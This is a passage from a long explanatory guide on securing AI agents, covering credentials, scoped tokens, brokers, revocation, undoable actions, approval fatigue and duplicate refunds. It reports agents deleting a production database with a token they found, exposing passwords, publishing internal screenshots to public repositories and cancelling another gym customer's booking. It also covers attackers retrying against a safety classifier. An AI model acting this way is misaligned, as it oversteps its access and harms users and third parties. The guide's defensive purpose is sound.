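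Railway has since made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already were. It also delays the deletion of backups and plans to revise its token-creation screens. For agents, Abdelwahab recommends a newer connection that uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and reaches only the projects the user selects. His claim that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue doesn't follow, because the PocketOS agent never used the route Railway had designed for agents. An agent with the new connection could do the same thing if an old token was still in a file.

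### Credentials an agent can find

Companies usually review the credentials they give an agent. The PocketOS case shows that they also need to consider the ones it can find. If G is the set of actions allowed by the credentials an agent is given, and F the set allowed by those it can find, then the agent's own access is

A = G ∪ F

which means that it includes every action in either set. At PocketOS, G apparently covered the staging work, while F covered everything in the Railway account. F can also grow as the agent works, because one found password may open a system that contains others. The effective-scope formula, E = U ∩ A ∩ T, offers little protection here. A service that accepts a found token usually has no information about the user or the task, so it cannot apply the other two limits.

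An agent may collect credentials without looking for them. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review and instead read all the computer's environment variables. These are settings the operating system makes available to running programs, and they often include passwords. The assistant exposed live production passwords and access tokens for human-resources systems, and repeatedly read whole configuration files across ten sessions. The account relies partly on the assistant's own admission.

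An agent can expose a password just by reading it. The password becomes part of the model's input, so it goes to the outside vendor if one runs the model, and it may remain in the session's log.

Coding agents can also leave new copies of credentials behind. When a user approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the command, including any password in it, to a settings file on the user's computer. The security firm Apiiro found such files in public repositories, where developers share code online, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). The exact number of leaked secrets, which included database passwords and keys, is unclear. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports 2,539 across 1,994 repositories, while the two figures InfoQ gives add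 up to 2,282.

Configuration files that connect agents to their tools through the Model Context Protocol also often contain keys in plain text, according to Knostic, a security vendor. It recommends having a script or a separate secrets manager supply the keys when the program starts. This keeps keys out of files that people share by accident, but the agent may still be able to read them. If the script puts a key into an environment variable, for example, an agent that can list those variables can read it.

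The more reliable remedy is to run the agent somewhere that contains no credentials except its own. For a coding agent, this could be a fresh container, a closed-off space on a computer with its own files and settings. Engineers should scan the container for passwords and tokens before the agent starts and replace any they find, since someone may already have copied them. Telling the agent not to open certain files also helps, but the agent may not follow the instruction.

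### Whose identity the agent uses

A credential also determines which name appears in the logs. The table shows four arrangements the refund agent could work under. Maria is a customer-service manager at the invented retailer, and customer 5521 owns the cracked kettle.

| Arrangement | What the payment log shows | What happens when someone revokes the access |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed human login | Maria paid the refund | Maria loses access too |
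| Shared service account | The customer-service account paid the refund | Every program that uses the account stops working |
| The agent's own identity | The refund agent paid the refund | The agent loses access for all customers, and nobody else is affected |
| Delegated access | The refund agent paid the refund for customer 5521 | The retailer can end access for one customer or for the agent as a whole |

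Letting an agent use a person's login is the quickest arrangement to set up, but it makes problems the hardest to investigate. If Maria gives the agent her password, the log cannot show whether she or the agent paid a suspicious refund. The agent also gets all her permissions, which may include some that refunds do not require, just as Amazon's Kiro had the permissions of the engineer operating it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has warned companies against giving agents people's passwords, according to Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*.

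An agent that uses an employee's login can publish material where the company may not look, as a large leak in 2026 showed. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations to public repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, developers had asked for before-and-after pictures of their changes, but GitHub's command-line program could not attach images, so the agents created new public repositories, put the pictures there and linked to them. In 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's personal username, so a company that checked only its official GitHub account would have missed it. An agent could not have published the pictures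 this way if it had used its own identity, with permission to write only to the company's private repositories.

A shared service account is an account that several programs use. Because it isn't tied to a person, it keeps working when an employee leaves. Railway's *Changelog #0288* describes keys of this sort, which let automated jobs sign in as a workspace instead of as a user. But the log then identifies only the workspace. When two agents share a credential, the time and content of a call may still point to one of them, so Borah (2026) exaggerates in *Governing AI Agent Identities* by arguing that the record of their actions "answers nothing". The larger problem comes during an incident. If the refund agent shares an account with the software that books deliveries, the retailer has to stop deliveries to stop refunds.

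An agent with its own identity has a separate entry in the company's list of accounts. Borah, who works for the security vendor Akto, recommends naming a responsible person when the company creates the account and basing permissions on a stated purpose. He gives the example of a support agent whose token came from an existing role during a two-week pilot. The agent stayed after the pilot ended, and its token could still read every customer's record when a hostile message arrived.

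Delegated access adds the identity of the person the agent is acting for. The agent still needs its own identity so that the log can distinguish the two. This is the best arrangement for the refund agent because the payment service can check both the customer's entitlement and the agent's limits. However, it reduces privacy, because the logs tie each customer to everything the agent did for them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people behind them. The retailer probably needs the customer's number in its payment log, but the email service may need only the agent's identity.

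Few organisations seem to have settled how to identify AI agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system for identifying them across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### A token for one refund

Delegated access is much safer when each token covers one small job. Suppose customer 5521 has logged in and picked order 8841, and the agent has decided to refund the $50 kettle. The retailer can issue a token for that refund in five steps.

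1. **Identify the agent.** When the agent's software starts, an identity service checks which program is running and on which machine. It then gives the software a short-lived proof of identity.
2. **Request the token.** The software sends a token issuer this proof, along with proof that the customer has logged in. It asks for permission to refund order 8841.
3. **Check the request.** The issuer confirms that the order belongs to this customer, that nobody has refunded it and that the agent may pay refunds of this size. It takes the price from the order record, so the model cannot raise it.
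4. **Issue the token.** The issuer writes the permission into a token and signs it with a secret key.
5. **Pay the refund.** The payment service checks the signature and the terms, pays the $50 and records the token's number so that nobody can use it again.

The finished token might contain the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The retailer's token service |
| On behalf of | Customer 5521 |
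| Acting program | Refund agent, copy 3 |
| Valid at | The payment service only |
| Permission | Refund up to $50 on order 8841, to the original card |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue |
| Token number | A unique number, valid once |

A common format for this is the JSON Web Token. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) describes it as a set of claims that the issuer can sign, encrypt or both. A claim is a statement such as "valid at the payment service only". Only the issuer can produce the signature, but anyone with the issuer's public key can check it. If the agent or an attacker changes $50 to $500 in a signed token, the signature no longer matches and the payment service refuses the token.

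Someone who steals this token can at worst trigger the $50 refund that the customer was about to receive. A thief with a permanent key to the payment service could keep issuing refunds until someone noticed. Borah recommends that a credential expire sooner than the company could expect to detect its misuse. For example, a key that lasts a year gives little protection to a company that takes three days to notice a theft.

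Short lifetimes are most useful when a token is lost or stolen. A five-minute token would have expired before the PocketOS agent looked for one. Short lifetimes do much less against a hijacked agent, because it can keep requesting new tokens. Stopping it then depends on the issuer's checks on each request.

### Standards and NIST's work

Companies can build most of this from existing standards. OAuth token exchange covers the second and fourth steps, in which a program trades one token for another that is narrower or meant for a different service. The new token can name both the user and the program acting for the user. The first step is called workload identity, and a workload is any running piece of software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE, a framework for giving workloads cryptographic identities,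 and SPIRE, software that implements it. It also lists SCIM, a standard that could create, update and revoke agents' identities across many systems. The Model Context Protocol already mainly uses OAuth to authorise agents.

These standards leave important choices open, such as how to describe a task in a token, and several groups are trying to fill the gaps at the same time. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) found two independent proposals called AAuth and a draft from the workload-identity group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. One AAuth proposal would extend OAuth, while the other now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation, a separate standards body. A retailer building an agent now would be wise to use the established parts and keep its own rules easy to change.

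The concept paper that Booth and colleagues wrote for NIST in February 2026 is mainly a list of questions, including how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to handle delegated authority and how to revoke an agent's keys. The eventual aim is a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. The first phase would cover agents inside a company and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore cover the refund agent but not a shopping agent that a customer sends to the retailer's website.

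The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In August Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, discussed these comments in a post for NIST, which argues that many of the difficulties are the same ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. A second post, by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October. But the practice guide is still some way off. In mid-November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments and describing the project as potential. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's new term for AI.)

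A related NIST project, on protecting tokens, is further along. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems* reports that NIST's draft warned of weaknesses in how organisations validate and revoke tokens. NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September. The report covers tokens in general, and the consultancy KPMG noted at the draft stage that guidance specific to AI agents would come later.

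### Keeping the secret in a broker

Many services cannot read a token made for one refund and accept only a long-lived key. A broker keeps that key away from the agent. It is a separate program that holds the secret and attaches it to calls that pass its checks. For the kettle refund it works like this:

1. The agent's software sends the broker its request and the one-refund token, but no payment key.
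2. The broker checks the token and confirms that the request matches it.
3. The broker adds the payment key and forwards the request to the payment service.
4. When the reply arrives, the broker removes any secrets from it and passes the rest to the agent.

One program can serve as both gateway and broker. The agent then cannot bypass the gateway, because the payment service rejects any direct call without a key.

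Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's paper, proposes a stricter version for coding agents, with three separate containers: one for the agent, which the design treats as untrusted, one for a hardened broker, and one for a runner with the privileges to carry out approved actions. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026) lists 16 available tools for agent identity and access, two of them open source or with an open-source edition. One of the 16, Aembit, keeps the credentials for other services out of the agent and gives each employee's personal agent its own identity, which the company can revoke separately. The index checked its entries against vendors' websites and other public sources, but its own lab tests were still pending, so the list is better evidence of what vendors offer than of how well the products work.

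Hiding a key behind a broker does not limit what the key can do. If the broker forwards every request, a hijacked agent can cause as much damage as if it held the key. Borah makes this point about secrets managers, which many companies treat as proof that they have restricted access when they have only changed where they store the key. The broker's checks and the payment service's own limits determine how much the agent can pay out.

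Critics reasonably object that a broker creates a single point of failure and an obvious target. The broker would be the fifth service that the refund agent depends on. If it also works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the other four, an average of 3 of the day's 600 refunds will hit a broken service, up from 2.4. The retailer can run two copies of the broker, but a faulty rule or an expired certificate that they share can make both fail at once.

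When the broker fails, refunds should stop. Leaving a spare payment key on the agent's machine for such failures would recreate the conditions of the PocketOS deletion, so any emergency key should be kept where only people can reach it.

The second concern is more serious, because an attacker who takes over the broker may get every key it holds. But the alternative is usually to scatter the same keys across laptops, settings files and agents, where they are harder to protect and replace. The broker can also be a much simpler program than the agent. It needs no AI model and can check an order number and an amount without interpreting the customer's message, so prompt injection doesn't work on it. Ordinary software flaws remain a risk. The retailer can reduce the damage from a takeover by running separate brokers for payments and email, and by giving the payment broker a key that can issue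 refunds but not transfer money elsewhere.

A broker is probably worth the trouble for an agent that moves money. A small firm whose agent only looks up delivery dates may do just as well with a narrow, short-lived token and no broker.

### Why revocation takes time

Revoking a credential means withdrawing it so that services refuse further calls, but the effect depends on how each service checks tokens.

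A service can check every token with the issuer, so a revoked token fails at the next check. But each call then has to wait for the issuer's reply, and an issuer outage can disrupt the service. Alternatively, the service can check the token's signature and expiry time locally. This is faster and works during an issuer outage, but the service can't detect that a token has been revoked. If the retailer revokes a 60-minute token one minute after issuing it, the payment service will keep accepting it for another 59 minutes.

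The longest possible delay is therefore close to the token's full lifetime. If revocation comes at a random moment in that lifetime, the average delay is half of it. The table shows the most an agent could pay out after revocation if a fault made it pay ten wrong $50 refunds a minute. It assumes that the token covers many refunds, that no hourly limit applies, and that the issuer refuses to renew the token.

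| How the payment service checks the token | Longest delay | Loss after revocation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Locally, with a 60-minute token | 60 minutes | $30,000 |
| Locally, with a 5-minute token | 5 minutes | $2,500 |
| With the issuer, reusing each answer for 1 minute | 1 minute | $500 |
| With the issuer, for every call | Almost none | Only refunds already in progress |

A limit of 100 refunds an hour would reduce the first figure to $5,000, which is one reason to keep such limits even when revocation works well. Tokens that each allow only one refund reduce the problem further, because once the issuer stops issuing them, the agent can use only the few it already holds.

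To speed up revocation without being contacted on every call, the issuer can send each service a list of revoked tokens to check locally. A revocation takes effect only when the updated list arrives, and a service that misses an update will go on accepting a revoked token. The issuer can also replace its signing key and tell services to reject the old one, but this invalidates every token signed with the old key, including tokens that did not need to be revoked. NIST's draft suggested both replacing signing keys automatically and providing a way to revoke specific tokens, according to a comparison of the draft with Keycloak, an identity server (Łaskawiec, 2026, *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*).

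In an emergency, the quickest way to cut off the agent may be to disable its account at the payment service, because that service makes the final decision. But large cloud services keep copies of their permission data on many machines, so even this change may take time to reach all of them. The retailer also has to know about every credential the agent could use. Revoking the PocketOS agent's staging access, for example, would have left the token for web addresses working.

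Borah recommends revoking credentials within seconds, and argues that the best single measure of how well a company controls its agents is how soon a credential becomes useless after it is compromised. This measure is useful but takes too little account of scope. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and react. If the token had not been able to delete volumes, the database would have been safe even if revoking the token took a week.

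Borah also advises companies to practise revocation before they need it. The retailer could issue a test token, have a program use it for a harmless look-up every second, then revoke it and note the time of the last successful look-up. It should repeat the test for each service the agent uses, since the order system may reject the token at once while the email service accepts it for another hour.

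## Approval and undo: which actions may go ahead alone

Revoking a credential stops an agent's next call but doesn't undo what the agent has already done. How much an agent may do alone should therefore depend on whether anyone can correct its mistakes, as well as on how much harm they would do.

An action is erasable if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, for example by putting back the old text of an order note. It is compensable if nobody can erase it but a new action, called a compensating action, can make up for most of the harm. The retailer can charge back a mistaken refund, but the customer will see both entries on his statement and his bank may refuse the charge. An action is final if nothing can make up for it. An email that sends one customer's address to another is final because a second email cannot make the recipient forget the address.

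Exact restoration is harder than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it:

1. Someone recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or just before the action.
2. The agent, or whoever it works for, already has permission to write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it.

A log of the agent's actions may meet the first condition and still be useless for undoing them, because it doesn't give anyone permission to restore the previous state.

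### The gym waiting list

The second condition mattered when an Australian man, Andrew, used his own AI agent to book a gym class. ABC News reported the case on 10 August 2026. The agent was OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person in first place, and the cancellation went through. When Andrew asked the agent to reverse it, it replied that it could not.

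*澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (紫牛新闻, 2026) reports the agent's explanation that the system did check permissions when someone joined the list, so only the removed customer could rejoin, and only at the back. The agent had not found out whether it could restore a place before testing whether it could cancel one.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect other people. Requiring approval might well have worked here, since Andrew objected as soon as he learned what had happened. But he could easily have approved a prompt that showed only a reservation number, and a less scrupulous user would have gained by approving the action. Only a permission check in the booking system would have protected the other customer regardless of who made the request.

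### Rules for the refund agent

Whether an action needs approval depends on more than whether it can be undone. An accurate confirmation email can't be unsent, but it does no harm. A $5,000 refund can in principle be recovered, but doing so may be very hard. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The invented retailer might adopt these rules.

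| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the logged-in customer's order | Nothing to undo | Go ahead |
| Add a note to that order | Erasable, from the version history | Go ahead |
| Refund up to $200 to the original card | Compensable, by charging the card | Go ahead |
| Refund more than $200, or add a goodwill payment | Compensable, with more to lose | Ask a manager, who pays it from her own account |
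| Email the address on the order | Final | Go ahead after a short delay |
| Email any other address | Final | Refuse |
| Refund to a different card | Often final, since a stranger may hold the card | Refuse |
| Delete an order or a customer's record | Final unless a backup survives | Refuse |

The agent may send ordinary emails without approval, although it can't unsend them, because asking about each one would mean 2,000 prompts a day. Waghmare and Sufi's software requires approval by default for every action that nobody can exactly undo. For this agent, that would cover all refunds and emails, or 2,600 prompts a day, which would take nearly 22 hours to answer at 30 seconds each.

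People also disagree about which class an action belongs to. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on a five-level scale. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in the final class. Sufi then reviewed a sample with the help of an AI model and rated 148 tools. Only 75 of these ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change or who could reverse it. Even the scale's designers found it hard to apply consistently, so the retailer should test its own labels by trying to undo the actions. Any unclassified action should get the strictest rule, as it does in Waghmare and Sufi's software.

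*POLAR* (2026) replaces classes with a score and rejects calls that fall below a threshold. An action with an exact inverse scores w, the weight attached to its label, and one with a compensating action scores

w × (1 − loss)

An external side effect scores zero. If w is 1 and a compensating action typically leaves 30% of the harm in place, the score is 0.7. This scoring is more fine-grained than three classes, but someone still has to estimate the loss.

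### Ways to make actions undoable

Engineers can often move an action into a safer class by changing the system that carries it out.

Delayed deletion hides an item and erases it only after a waiting period, such as the 48 hours Railway now allows. This works if someone notices the deletion in time and the agent is not permitted to shorten the wait. With staged changes, the agent prepares its work in a draft or a copy, and a separate step applies it. Coding agents often work this way, proposing a change that someone compares with the existing code before accepting it.

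Restoring an earlier version from a version history can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file, in 48 trials. Restoring the whole old file erased any changes a colleague had made since. Merging the versions preserved those changes when they were in a separate paragraph, and left the decision to a person when they overlapped with the agent's edit. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also erased a row that someone else had added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a perfect recovery. An undo procedure should therefore check for later changes first.

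Delayed sending gives people time to cancel a message that would otherwise be final. The refund agent sends about 167 emails an hour over a twelve-hour day. If a fault puts wrong information in all of them and someone notices after 40 minutes, about 111 customers will have received one if there is no delay. With a 15-minute delay, the retailer can still cancel about 42 of those emails, and with a 40-minute delay it can cancel them all.

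The same method works for money. Customers are used to waiting days for a card refund, so holding each one for an hour would barely inconvenience them. In the earlier example, where a fault paid out $20,000 in 40 minutes, the retailer could have cancelled every wrong refund before the money left. However, the delay only helps if a person or an automatic check examines the refunds during that hour.

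Backups are a last resort, so the agent must not be able to reach them. They belong in a separate account whose credentials never appear on the agent's machine, ideally in storage that blocks all changes for a fixed period. Engineers also need to practise restoring them, because a backup can fail unnoticed for months.

### The television edit

A Swedish television series missed its autumn premiere in 2026 because a backup failed, though many outlets first reported the case as an AI disaster. On 14 October, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a claim by sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of *The Challenge*, and that the agent had deleted the whole edit, which represented many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it was unaware of any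 AI involvement, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the agent's role as disputed.

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved. The channel's programme director said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can recut the season, and the launch has moved to 2027.

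TV4's account is more credible than Aftonbladet's, even though TV4 has a reputation to protect. It comes from a named executive after an investigation, whereas Aftonbladet's sources were anonymous. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* noted that no report explained what the agent was supposed to be doing on the server. The case is therefore poor evidence about agents. It is still good evidence for keeping backups, because a working copy of the edit would have saved the premiere no matter who or what deleted the original.

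### Sagas

Many jobs involve several systems, and a failure halfway leaves some steps done and others not. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for long database jobs that they called a saga. It divides the job into steps T₁ to Tₙ and pairs them with compensating steps C₁, C₂ and so on. If the job fails after step Tⱼ, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, so that the full sequence is

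T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For the cracked kettle, the saga might look like this.

| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| 1. Mark the order as refunded | Remove the mark |
| 2. Book a courier to collect the kettle | Cancel the collection |
| 3. Pay the $50 | Charge the card $50 |
| 4. Email the customer | None; a correction is the best available |

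Steps that are hard to undo should come last. If the payment comes last and fails, the software cancels the courier booking and removes the mark, and the customer never hears of it. If the retailer paid first and the courier booking then failed, the software would have to take $50 back from a customer who had done nothing wrong.

A saga's intermediate results are visible, so other programs and people may act on them before the compensation runs. If several agents are working at once, undoing one agent's work may also require coordinating with the others (*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*).

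### Rollback for AI agents

Sagas were designed for jobs whose steps programmers know in advance, while an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *SagaLLM* (2025) adapted the method by recording each step's inputs, outputs and context, then compensating for one failed operation or a whole workflow. But Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues write in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) that it relies on a language model to find the compensating actions, which the model can get wrong.

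Their own system leaves more of the recovery to ordinary code. It logs every tool call and its result. When a call fails, the system retries it if the fault seems temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes back through the log and runs the compensating action for each completed step. For example, if an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but cannot book a car, the system cancels the hotel and the flight. On complex problems from two sets of simulated tasks, it was 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery led by a language model, both in time and in the amount of text the model had to process. These figures don't measure how completely it would repair the damage in a live business.

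If the system finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is dangerous. The refund agent's email has no compensating action, so the system could report a complete rollback while the customer still has a message promising money that the retailer has taken back. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification may need more work.

Software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the outside world, according to *Revisable by Design* (2026). *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews earlier systems and concludes that a local log or transaction is not enough to guarantee those effects. Resetting only the agent can add to the damage. If someone returns the refund agent to a point before it refunded the kettle, its context no longer contains the payment, and it may request the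 same refund again.

### Who approves and what they need to see

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise a hostile message could lead the agent to treat an action as needing no approval.

Asking makes financial sense when

p × c × L > k

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c the chance that the approver catches the error, L the loss that nobody could recover afterwards, and k the cost of a review. Suppose 1% of refund requests are wrong, a review costs $0.40 of a manager's time, and the retailer can recover nothing from a mistaken refund. Reviewing a $200 refund pays off if the manager catches more than 20% of the errors. For a $50 refund, she would have to catch more than 80%. If the retailer can usually charge mistakes back, L is smaller and the threshold should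 be higher.

To catch problems, the approver has to see the exact call the agent will send, who it affects, and whether anyone can undo it. Maria, the retailer's customer-service manager, should get the price and any earlier refunds directly from the order system, because the agent's summary may repeat a false claim from the customer's message. Her approval should cover only that call, so if the amount changes from $250 to $450, the agent has to submit a new request.

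If nobody answers an approval request, the action should not go ahead. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. The retailer could pass the request to a second manager after two hours and let it expire after a day. If someone approves it, the payment service should check the order again, because the customer may already have received his money some other way.

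Waiting for approval can also do harm. If a customer cancels an order an hour before dispatch and no manager is available, the goods will leave the warehouse anyway. The agent could put the order on hold, which can be undone, and leave the cancellation for a manager to approve.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Anthropic earlier reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, a figure that Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* discusses. By August 2026, users approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

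Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic got stronger evidence by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers protecting their own systems might do better, because the testers had little to lose in a test environment. Even so, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, so the low rejection rate suggests that permission prompts do not work well.

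Permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point skipped permission checks altogether or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with checks off.

People seem to engage more with approval requests for larger decisions than with constant prompts about single commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Many of these rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a danger the user spotted, but they suggest that people are reading the plans. Resilient Cyber concludes that human approval is not functioning as a meaningful safety control, which may be true of the constant prompts.

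### Alternatives to constant prompts

The simplest response to fatigue is to ask less often. If managers reviewed only refunds above $200, and these made up 2% of the retailer's 600 daily refunds, they would see 12 requests a day, few enough to read properly. The retailer could also test its approvers by occasionally inserting a request they ought to reject, with the payment disabled. The results would give it an estimate of c for its own staff.

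Better rules for when to ask for approval can flag more attacks, but they do not necessarily reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs under different approval rules. A rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have asked for approval of 18 of the 29 attack actions. A rule that also considered what the agent had read earlier in the session would have flagged all 29, while prompts in the harmless runs rose only from 1,895 to 1,904. It flagged the extra 11 only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. Approvers may still let a flagged attack through. If they caught 13.6% of attacks, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about four of the 29.

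An AI classifier can also review each action. Claude Code's auto mode blocks calls that its classifier classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product. Its comparison of real sessions is also less convincing than the experiment, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

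An attacker can also look for the classifier's mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks designed to get past it, and after improvements it still missed 7%. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once about half the time. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, which would reduce that chance to about 20%. The independence assumption is crude, but the estimate shows why a classifier needs a limit on repeated attempts.

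Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches to manual review when the agent comments on other people's code. This distinction is sensible because he can usually repair his own files, but his colleagues may read a comment before he can correct it.

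Fixed limits work without an attentive person or an accurate classifier. The payment service refuses a refund to a different card every time, however many requests have come before it. Such limits take work to set up and maintain, and Anthropic describes closed-off environments for coding agents as safe but high-maintenance for the same reason. The retailer can write most of its refund rules once, so that managers review only the dozen requests a day that need judgement. A classifier makes more sense for a coding agent, because nobody can predict the agent's next command, provided that backups and permissions limit the damage from dangerous commands the classifier misses.

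## When a tool call fails, repeats or returns something wrong

The rules for approving and undoing actions depend on someone knowing which actions took place, and a tool failure can leave that unclear. For example, if the payment service stops replying halfway through a refund, the agent cannot tell whether the customer has received the money.

A tool that an agent depends on can fail in five ways:

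- **Refusal:** the tool rejects the call, perhaps because of a bad credential, a renamed field or an amount over the limit.
- **Slowness:** the tool works but takes longer than the job can wait.
- **Unknown outcome:** the agent's software asks for a change and gets no reply, so the change may or may not have happened.
- **Wrong or stale answer:** the reply arrives on time and in the right format, but its content is false or out of date.
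- **Compromise:** an attacker controls the tool or has stolen credentials from the company that runs it.

| Failure | How to detect it | What an improvising agent tends to do | What the design should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An error code or message | Look for a way round it, or report success anyway | Retry only if the cause is temporary; otherwise report the reason to a person |
| Slowness | A timer on each call | Call again at once | Set a time limit, space out retries, and stop calling a service that keeps failing |
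| Unknown outcome | No reply to a request for a change | Ask again, often in different words | Look up what happened, and repeat the request only under its original label |
| Wrong or stale answer | Checks on dates, amounts and totals, or a second source | Use the answer | Check the answer first, and hold any change that depends on it |
| Compromise | Calls from unfamiliar addresses, unusually large exports, a vendor's warning | Carry on, because the tool still works | Revoke the credentials and cut the connection |

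Wrong answers from tools are hard to find in logs. In the fault-injection tests of *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a failed tool left an error status and a slow one left a gap of about 15 seconds. An altered answer could be detected only by comparing the log with a run of the same task without the fault, and a retailer has no such run for a live customer's request.

### A refund paid twice

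Suppose the payment service does not check for earlier refunds. The customer with the cracked kettle could then receive his $50 twice:

1. The agent requests the refund, and the payment service sends the money.
2. The network loses the confirmation. After 30 seconds the agent's software gives up waiting and reports a timeout to the model.
3. The model takes the timeout to mean that the refund failed, and requests it again.
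4. The payment service treats this as a new request and sends another $50.

An idempotency key prevents the second payment by letting the receiver recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Before the first attempt, the agent's software creates a key such as "refund-8841-kettle", saves it and attaches it to the request. The payment service records the key and the payment in a single step. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original confirmation without paying again. A token valid for one refund would also block the second payment, but a reply that the token has already been used doesn't confirm that the customer received the refund.

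The key fails if the software creates a new one for each request, because when the model asks for the refund a second time, the software will label it as a different refund. A key computed from the request's text has the same weakness, because the model may write "cracked kettle" the first time and "damaged kettle" the second. Agents tend to change their requests. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models. Depending on the fault, agents then called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, but did so with identical arguments in fewer than 2%.

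Ordinary software should therefore build the key from facts the model cannot rephrase, such as the order number, the item and the type of action. If the key left out the item and the customer later returned a toaster from the same order, the service would send back the kettle's confirmation and pay nothing. If a request reuses a key with a different amount, the service should refuse it and alert someone. The service also needs to keep keys for longer than anyone might retry. If it deletes them after 24 hours, it could pay again when an engineer restarts a failed job two days later.

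A key normally prevents duplicates only within the service that records it. If the agent responds to the timeout by sending a $50 gift card through another tool, the customer may end up with both.

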